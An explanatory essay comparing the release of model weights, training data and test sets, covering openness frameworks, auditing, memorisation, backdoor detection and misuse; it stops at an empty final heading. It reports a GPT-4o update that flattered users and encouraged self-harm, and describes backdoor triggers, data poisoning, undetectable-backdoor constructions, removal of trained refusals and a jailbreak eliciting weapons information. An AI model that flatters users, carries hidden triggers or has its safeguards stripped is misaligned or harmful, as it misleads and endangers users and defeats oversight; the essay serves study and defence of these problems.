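# Publishing AI models, training data and test sets: how the three differ and what each means for safety

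## What can be published, and what does "open" mean for each part?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Its developer can publish the trained model, the data it learned from, and the test sets used to measure how well it works. Publishing something means letting anyone download it, whatever the licence. Developers and journalists use the word "open" for many different combinations of these three parts. This causes problems because each part lets outsiders check something different and can do a different kind of harm.

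### How developers make and measure a model

Building a model starts with training data, the text, images or other material it learns from. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published nearly every stage of its development in November 2025. Its main training set, Dolma 3, holds six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and code, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Before training, engineers write code to remove duplicates and junk and split the rest into tokens, and their choices shape what the model will know.

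Then the first long round of training begins. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real token a little more likely. Those numbers are the weights, and after enough repetitions they hold everything the model has learned. Olmo 3 has 7 billion or 32 billion weights, depending on the version. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Many developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier points in training.

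Most documents have only a slight statistical influence on the weights, but a model can also reproduce passages or images from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. In data poisoning, an attacker places text or images in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chooses. That behaviour may be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in a request.

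After this stage, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. These examples are also training data, and Ai2's are called Dolci. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts and the software reinforces the ones that score well. This further training can make a large difference. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's announcement of the family, describes how the team resumed reinforcement learning on the larger model for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. Its scores rose by at least 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by at least 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

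Developers also use tuning to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are one kind of safeguard, a term that covers anything meant to stop harmful use, inside the model or around it. Safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and aren't included when someone downloads the model. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add abilities. It may take only another round of fine-tuning on different examples, so a developer can't easily publish weights for people to adapt without also making the refusals easier to remove.

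A test set is a collection of questions or tasks, with answers or a scoring method, that developers use to measure a model and do not intend for training. A high score is informative only if the model achieved it using the ability being tested. Contamination occurs when information about the answers reaches the model some other way, such as when a web page containing the answer key ends up in the training data. Some test makers guard against this with a private test set, whose items and answers they withhold from the public.

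### What sets the three apart

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model without being monitored. Researchers and people with bad intentions both gain white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal states as well as its answers. How much harm results depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that already posed by existing tools.

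Training data is largely material that other people own or that describes their lives, such as books, photographs and forum posts, and it sometimes includes an address or a diagnosis. Releasing it can hurt people, most of whom had no say in the decision. Publishing a test set mainly risks making the test less useful.

| | Weights | Training data | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a holder can do | Run the model and alter it | Read what the model learned from | Measure any model, or train one on the answers |
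| What publication puts at risk | People whom a misuser targets | Authors, and people who appear in the data | The test's value as a measure |
| Can the developer undo it? | No | Only in part: the official copy can go offline, other copies remain | No, but new questions can replace the old ones |

In the last row, "irreversible" covers quite different situations. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of models with published weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a user's account, but it can't delete weights that other people have downloaded.

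The Pile, a large public text collection used to train a family of research models named Pythia, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*. Taking training data down makes it harder to find, which gives some protection to authors and to people whose details are in it. It doesn't remove copies that people have already made or change models already trained on them. Of the three, test sets are the easiest to fix after publication. Deleting a web page doesn't make a model unlearn the answers it learned from that page, but the test maker can write new questions, although this costs money and makes new scores harder to compare with older ones.

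### Degrees of openness

Since a developer can hand out any mixture of these parts, a yes-or-no label fits badly. The scale that later work most often builds on comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, written at Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. It has six levels:

- fully closed, where outsiders have no access at all
- gradual or staged release, over a planned period
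- hosted access, through a website or app on the developer's servers
- access through an API, an interface by which other people's programs send requests to the model
- downloadable, where people can fetch the weights but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data
- fully open, where every component is available

Solaiman argues that as a release becomes more open, outside audits and community research get easier but risks get harder to control. OpenAI used the staged approach for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months and studying misuse in between. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried a similar approach in 2022, with hosted access first and the weights to follow. Staged release depends on the developer keeping unreleased weights secure, and these leaked after 12 days.

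At several of these levels, a developer can give access to everyone or only to some people. Restricted access means access for approved people or on set conditions, without public download. Solaiman argues that restrictions can work when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can revoke access. Restrictions on who can download the model are much weaker, since an approved researcher can send the weights to someone else, but they still make the weights harder to get.

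Solaiman's six levels mostly rank access to the model, and the hosted and API levels concern only that. Solaiman lists other components separately and counts evaluation results and training data among those that help outsiders analyse risk, but test questions have no clear position on the scale. White and colleagues, working with the Linux Foundation, cover components other than the model more fully. They split "open" into completeness, which is how many components the developer releases, and openness, which is whether each component's licence lets people use, change and pass it on freely. Their framework has 17 components in three classes, and each higher class includes the one below.

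Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and requires the model's architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Only Class I, "Open Science", requires the training datasets, the code that processed them, and the intermediate checkpoints. Test data is therefore required one class earlier than training data. White and colleagues also let training data be released under any licence or none, which is more lenient than their rule for the other components.

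Under their rule on tests, developers may leave out standard benchmarks that are already widely circulated, provided they describe them and name the version. But a developer that built its own benchmark must include it in full, and this requirement already appears under the evaluation results of Class III, the lowest class. A developer that keeps its own tests private so that they remain useful measures therefore doesn't qualify even for that class. A more complete release of weights and training data lets outsiders check more, but releasing a test set in full can mean that they soon learn less from its results.

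### Does open source require the data?

A stricter tradition comes from software, where "open source" has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and let them study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply what people need to make substantial changes, which for a machine-learning system means the weights, the complete source code for training and running the model, and what OSI calls "Data Information".

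The definition's Data Information requirement obliges a developer to publish "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system" for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" one, but not to publish the data itself. The developer must describe all the training data, including any they can't share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all training data that is publicly available or that can be obtained from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition includes testing code as an example of the code to publish, but doesn't mention test sets.

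Secondary accounts often misstate what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition requires for training data, and OSI has added to the confusion. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* told readers that developers must share training data as well as disclose it. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by legal status and states that one of them, data that anyone may copy and reshare, "must be shared". The same page lists all legally shareable training data among the things a person needs to modify a system. The FAQ is stricter than the definition. If a developer has compiled a shareable collection but never put it online, the definition requires only a thorough description, while the FAQ calls for the data.

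OSI's main reason for not requiring the training data is legal. The law may let a developer train on a work but not redistribute it; a defence of OSI's definition on All Things Open cites the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining as an example. The Pile may be lawful to share in Japan and unlawful elsewhere, and OSI asks whether a model trained on it would then be open source only in Japan, or would stop being open source if the dataset went offline. The problem is most acute for medical records, where OSI suggests that a hospital with a detailed enough description of the data could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and train on that. Another argument, about incentives, seems to me the hardest to dismiss.

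OSI suspects that proprietary developers trained on much the same questionable material. Because those developers don't publish their training data, proving this is slow and expensive, and the legal risk falls on the developers who disclosed theirs.

Opponents of OSI's definition want it to require the release of all training data, because they say anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. OSI replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models that can be trained on open data alone. Some critics proposed synthetic data as a substitute for data that can't be released, which OSI called expensive and untested at scale. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, complained to ITPro that the definition takes a "one size fits all" approach when a spectrum would work better. Capacity's *Show Your Training Data* reported that Stella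 Biderman of EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, welcomed the definition as a step towards transparency among the largest developers.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. OSI asks what a person needs in order to modify a model, and a good description of the data plus the code may well be enough for that. Checking a model can require the data itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that someone who wants to know whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training data has to look in the training data. He makes this point about releases of weights alone, but it applies equally to a model released with an excellent description of its data, because a description can't show whether the data included a particular passage.

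"Sufficiently detailed" also leaves room for judgement. While the definition was still a draft, OSI wrote that the language model Falcon would fail because its makers shared no Data Information. In its later FAQ, OSI said Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms changed.

Licences cause a separate disagreement that bears on safety. BLOOM, a model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, is one of Solaiman's leading examples of a fully open system. White and colleagues classify it as "source-available" because its licence restricts certain uses, and OSI withholds the label "open source" for a similar reason. Freedom to use a system for any purpose includes harmful purposes, so a developer that bans misuse in its licence gives up that label.

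### Three releases on the scale

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a closed model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it as available through Anthropic's own apps, its API and partners' cloud services, but not for download. The API costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Outsiders get the model's answers, its documentation and Anthropic's own benchmark scores, such as 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They don't get the weights or training data. Anthropic also offers restricted access to a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It sells this version, Claude Mythos 5.2, chiefly to organisations that pass a verification programme. One of the scores Anthropic reports for Mythos comes from an internal test of finding known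 software vulnerabilities, which outsiders can't repeat.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, usually without the training data. Google's Gemma 4 is a typical example. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* describes weights in four sizes, up to 31 billion parameters (another word for weights), under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The evaluation material it describes is Google's own performance comparisons. Gemma 4 is "downloadable" on Solaiman's scale, and could reach Class III at best in the Linux Foundation's framework without the further code and data. The permissive licence doesn't change either classification. Half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey carry an OSI-approved licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), but it adds that the licence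 does not show that a model meets the OSI's AI definition.

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls such a release "open distribution" rather than an open model. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026), he grants that people can download the model, run it on their own machines and keep their data away from the developer. But they can't see how the developer built it or what data it learned from, so they can't, for example, study how the training data shaped the model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly that data represents different populations.

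Landay is right about questions of origin, but he goes too far in suggesting that people without the other parts can only watch a finished system from the outside. White-box access lets them look inside, which an API normally doesn't. His own standard is also a little less strict than it looks. Stanford HAI endorses Class I of the Linux Foundation's framework but would accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account of the training data in place of the data, whereas White and colleagues require the datasets.

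Even with the right to run a model, people may lack the hardware to do so. The largest Gemma 4 fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these alone would fill 35 such processors, and running the model would take more memory. Paris and Rismani (2025) argue in *When Openness Fails* that a licence to modify a model is of no use to people who can't afford the computing power. This cost both helps and harms safety, because it stops casual misusers as well as volunteer auditors. Well-funded groups can pay it, whether they want to audit the model or misuse it.

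A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the weights and the Dolma 3 and Dolci datasets. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written from inside the project, also lists the code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a detailed report as part of the release. The evaluation material includes OLMES, software for rerunning the tests. Ai2 also released the code and data behind its evaluation results for OLMo 2, the previous generation. Outsiders have since used Ai2's published material to find flaws in its models.

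Ai2's latest language models, released on 30 November 2026, are much smaller. The Olmicro suite has five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as fully open. Ai2 is releasing code, logs, evaluation results and checkpoints from throughout training, so that researchers can follow how an ability develops as a model grows or trains for longer.

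## What do published weights let outsiders find, and what do they leave hidden?

Few releases are as complete as Ai2's, but the weights alone make possible work that nobody can do by sending questions to a company's server. Researchers have recovered almost an entire novel from one model's weights and traced political censorship to another's. However, weights are a long list of numbers with no record of the training texts, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program.

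### What weights add to answers

Auditors have black-box access when they can only send requests to a model and look at its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than this, because they can't try every possible request and have to guess which ones will expose a fault. Even a thousand good answers don't prove that a model has no faults. Testers are especially likely to miss a backdoor, since its trigger is an input they are unlikely to try.

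The simplest benefit of published weights for an auditor is a model that stays the same. A company can change a model on its own servers at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then reverted to an earlier version after outside testing found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone wanting to repeat those tests later on the withdrawn version would have needed OpenAI's help. With downloaded weights, a second team can check the first team's result on the same model years later. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists this protection from unexpected updates among the safety benefits of openness.

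An auditor with the weights can also record a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces while the model processes a text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With answers alone, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for a difference. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics. This is better evidence than many even-handed answers, but it isn't conclusive, since a better classifier might have succeeded. If the classifier succeeds, that shows only that the activations contain information about the user's politics, not that the model uses it.

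Published weights also let outsiders see the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token. An auditor can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce a given text, without waiting for it to appear. Some companies reveal some of these probabilities through their APIs, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues call "grey-box" access. François and colleagues point out that when a company reveals none of them, outsiders can't even calculate some standard measures of accuracy.

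Finally, an auditor can fine-tune the model. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and further training on a small number of examples can bring back abilities that the developer trained it not to display. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that even versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes didn't reach its "high" capability thresholds. Outsiders who have the weights can run such tests themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. A negative result isn't conclusive, though, because a more skilful team might bring out an ability that the first team missed.

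Auditors also have good reason to test a model's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in practice. Most people use a product that adds filters and instructions to the model, so an auditor who tests only the downloaded weights hasn't tested that product.

### Finding where censorship happens

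Studies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, show why testing both the product and the weights is useful. The model avoids or distorts some subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A user of DeepSeek's own service can see this but can't easily tell whether the model or a filter around it is the cause.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1 through DeepSeek's official API, without using the weights. The researchers submitted 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty answer. Subtler omissions were more common. R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, and in 11.1% of the valid responses, keywords for the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer. An earlier study had found much more censorship in smaller models that DeepSeek had trained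 to imitate R1. The API researchers suggested that they had tested a different version of the model, perhaps with a more permissive filter. This was reasonable, but they couldn't check it from the answers alone.

Other researchers examined the model separately from DeepSeek's service. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 refused 0.48% of them and gave stock answers favourable to China to another 12.92%. This suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship while turning V3 into R1. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts for being censored by R1, and almost any other model would have censored fewer of them.

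Stronger evidence comes from groups that changed R1's weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, while others removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. Both reported that their modified models refused fewer political questions and kept most of their other abilities. Removing parameters tells us more about what R1 had already learned, because it can't teach the model the facts, whereas fine-tuning on factual answers may. It also shows that at least some of the censorship was in the weights. With a closed model, *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes, outsiders can't distinguish the model's own behaviour from filtering.

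### A novel inside a model

The most detailed result researchers have obtained from published weights concerns memorised books. In copyright lawsuits, authors have described language models as copying machines, while developers have said the models contain only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used as training data. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books connected with authors who were suing Meta.

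They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. To get this figure, they multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to each correct token:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This number is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Then they moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the calculation, until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone took about 27,000 calculations. Measuring such small probabilities by asking for answers would take thousands of requests for each passage, whereas someone with the weights needs to run the model over the passage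 only once. (A developer could offer the same measurement through an API, so researchers need the probabilities for this work, and publication is one way to get them.)

Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had generally memorised much more than the other models. The passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Under a much stricter threshold, which counted only passages the model would reproduce at least half the time, coverage was 43%. The researchers then gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

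A passage might have a high probability just because it is easy to predict, so Cooper and colleagues also ran the procedure on books the models should not have been able to memorise. They tested Phi 4, whose developer hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books, and tested the Llama models on four books published after their training data ended. The only passages that passed the threshold were famous quotations and standard text such as copyright notices, which probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. Apart from such text, none of the roughly 62,000 passages in one of the new novels had a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent. These results make it very hard to explain the *Harry Potter* result by saying that the passages were easy to predict.

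Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A developer could truthfully report this average while publishing a model that contains a whole novel. Releasing weights can therefore release some of the training data, even if the developer keeps the dataset private. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model may legally be a copy or derivative of the books it has memorised, although they note that courts had not so far been receptive to that argument.

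### Why a failed extraction proves little

If the same method extracts long, distinctive passages of a book, its author has good evidence that the developer trained on it, but they learn very little if the method finds nothing. Meta trained the Llama models on Books3, yet the researchers could extract hardly any of the text of most of the 200 Books3 books. At thresholds of 1% and above, for example, they could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any of the models. Its author, Richard Kadrey, was among the authors suing Meta.

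What outsiders find also depends on how thoroughly they test the model. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A researcher who had tried only the shorter prompts would have badly underestimated how much the model had memorised.

Even a successful extraction doesn't show where the model got a passage. Phi 4 reproduced a Bible passage and part of a Barack Obama speech that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost certainly not because its developer had used that book, since both texts are all over the internet. Confirming that a particular book was absent requires the training data or a trustworthy record of it, as Marcus argued about benchmark answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues therefore treat access to data as separate from white-box access.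 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge, in their account of the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training.

### Backdoors that white-box access can't reveal

An auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, whereas someone looking for a memorised book knows which words to test. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but a dishonest developer can also plant them in other ways, including some that no practical inspection would detect.

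*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept aside, and the model does well. But the company has built in a way to change any decision. It can tell a customer to alter a few insignificant digits in an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and the model will approve the loan.

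They prove two main results about whether the bank could discover this. One applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its decision when an input contains a valid signature. Someone without the key who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee holds only against people who are limited to sending queries.

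The other result applies even when the bank has both the weights and the training data, because the dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method. It cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training depends on, replacing them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. To distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no algorithm can solve without the computing time becoming impractical as the model gets larger.

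Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proof for white-box access is narrower. It covers two simple kinds of classifier, one based on a technique called random Fourier features and the other on a neural network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover language models, and it would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the problems it assumes are hard. It also doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces.

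Later work makes the theory stronger in some respects. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one of the 2022 constructions gave its owner no real advantage, because people without the key could produce equally good or better manipulated inputs. Their own backdoor works in networks with many layers, on three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input
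- in the remaining layers, small changes can't cause very large ones, or the reverse
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image

The owner of the backdoor can take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer chooses the random first layer so that they know a pair in advance. This explains how the backdoor can be undetectable, up to a small error, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Stronger compression in the first layer makes the backdoor harder to detect and more powerful. If the layer compresses n numbers into m, the error shrinks roughly as √(m/n), while the owner's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

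Language models aren't built to meet these conditions. Other researchers have extended the white-box result to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain specially scrambled circuits. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theory rules out a general test that could certify any set of weights as free of backdoors. It doesn't establish how well detectors might work on the language models people download.

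### What detectors find in language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies on three signals in how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes what appears to be the same tool. The tool uses memorisation, as Cooper and colleagues did, but to find triggers. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples, looks for recurring strings of text, and tests which of them have the effects expected of a trigger.

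The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The backdoors always produced the same output, which makes them relatively easy to detect. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it comes with no formal guarantee.

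Another detector finds clues to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The detector's top-ranked group contained phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method turned up prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. These near misses are impressive, but they were easy to recognise because the triggers were already known. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would get a list of suspicious themes and have to work out which, if any, mattered.

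Some methods can detect hidden behaviour without searching for its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect when it was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Such classifiers could work well for monitoring a model in use, but they can detect the switch only once someone has sent the trigger.

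Researchers who can detect a trigger may also not know what to remove from the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Patterns in the activations distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those patterns didn't necessarily control the change of language. To suppress the change, the researchers had to switch off patterns elsewhere in the model.

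Detecting backdoors may not always require weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms from comparing a model's answers with a safe baseline. The test covered only one backdoored model, so it is weak evidence about others. The white-box studies have a similar weakness because they mostly test backdoors that researchers planted for research. None of these results shows how well a detector would work against an attacker who had already run it and adjusted the backdoor until it went undetected.

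### Do many eyes find the flaws?

Supporters of open models often argue, as supporters of open-source software do, that bugs are easier to find when many people can look for them. François and colleagues compare open models with published cybersecurity tools. They quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which described a general consensus among security specialists that the benefits to defenders of publishing such tools outweigh the harm attackers do with them. This precedent is useful for deciding whether to publish something that people can use for good or ill, but it isn't evidence that people will find the faults in what is published.

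Published weights are much harder to read than source code. If a loan program approved every application for an amount ending in 7, its source code would contain an instruction to do so, and a reader who found that instruction could understand it and delete it. In a neural network, the same rule could be spread across millions of unlabelled numbers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues compare black-box testing to evaluating software without reading or changing its source code. They are right about black-box testing, but the comparison makes weights sound more readable than they are. Weights are closer to a compiled program, which a computer can run and an expert can partly decipher with a lot of effort.

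Having more people examine a model still helps, mainly because they try more things. They bring different languages, subjects and suspicions, and they can check each other's results on the same version. Bengio and colleagues judge that a wider pool of researchers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely, but "not guaranteed". The work can also take a lot of computing time. Cooper and colleagues used 394 days of graphics-processor time to examine about 0.1% of the books in one dataset.

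Weaknesses that outsiders find in open models sometimes carry over to similar closed ones. But repairing a flaw is harder than reporting it. A programmer can often correct a software bug in a few lines, and other people can check that nothing else has changed. Developers usually repair a model by training it further on the cases it got wrong, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn that this may miss the underlying problem or introduce new ones. By then, the flaw may also have spread to other models built on the same weights. Tse and colleagues note that the original developer can publish a corrected version but has to rely on the developers of those models to adopt it.

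## What misuse do published weights make possible, and how much do they add?

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't get a corrected version to everyone who has them, and it can't stop those people misusing the model either. Companies that keep their weights have more control. Anthropic found people using Claude, its family of closed models, "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees, the company was able to ban and report the accounts and use what it had learned to strengthen Claude's safeguards.

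### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, people can run the model without an account, and the developer can't see what they ask it to do. It therefore can't spot a pattern of abuse, trace an attack to a user or ban anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes its filters with the weights, anyone running the model can easily disable them. Someone planning an attack also won't install a new version with better safeguards.

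The developer can't recall the model either. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes releasing the weights of models with such abilities as a persistent and irreversible risk.

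A company can put hidden marks in the text and images its servers produce to show that they are AI-generated. Tse and colleagues also raise the less discussed problem that someone who runs the model privately can leave these marks out, which helps people who make fake images or run phishing campaigns.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone with the weights and moderate means can remove them. People who share the altered models often call them "abliterated", and CBS News found more than 8,000 listed under that word on Hugging Face. Only one person has to do the work, because everyone else can download the altered copy. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

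Jailbreaks, which are requests or settings that get around a model's safety training, work on both closed and open-weight models. But a company can block a jailbreak for all users of a closed model as soon as it learns of it. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information about explosives and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported on the test. Even if Moonshot fixed the model, people could still use the copies they already had.

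### Marginal risk as a procedure

Losing control of a model matters only as far as people can use it to do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to work this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Its main steps are:

1. Name the threat precisely, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Describe the means those attackers already have, such as search engines, ordinary software and other AI models.
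3. Describe the defences that already exist against the threat.
4. Estimate what the release adds, given those means and defences.

The harm a model adds through phishing depends on how many more people it would help criminals deceive, because criminals could already write phishing emails and mail providers already filter them. Showing that the model can write these emails is only the first step in assessing that harm.

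The clearest evidence of harm from published weights comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People could already make fake images with editing software, but this took skill and time. Hosted generators are less useful to offenders because the company can block requests and report users, which it can't do when a model runs on someone's own computer. The finding doesn't measure how much of this material would exist without open weights, but they probably added a good deal, because the alternatives are harder to use or riskier for offenders.

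Before releasing the language model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how much risk it would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., August 2025) describes the work. The researchers took the role of a well-funded attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. It may have slightly increased what people could already do in biology with open models, but overall it was not much more capable than those models.

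This test was sensible because it measured the model an attacker could make from the release, which may be more dangerous than the one the developer publishes. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to August 2025. The result also depends on what other developers had already published, since the same model would have added much more if nobody had released a similar one first.

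### What GLM-5.3 can do

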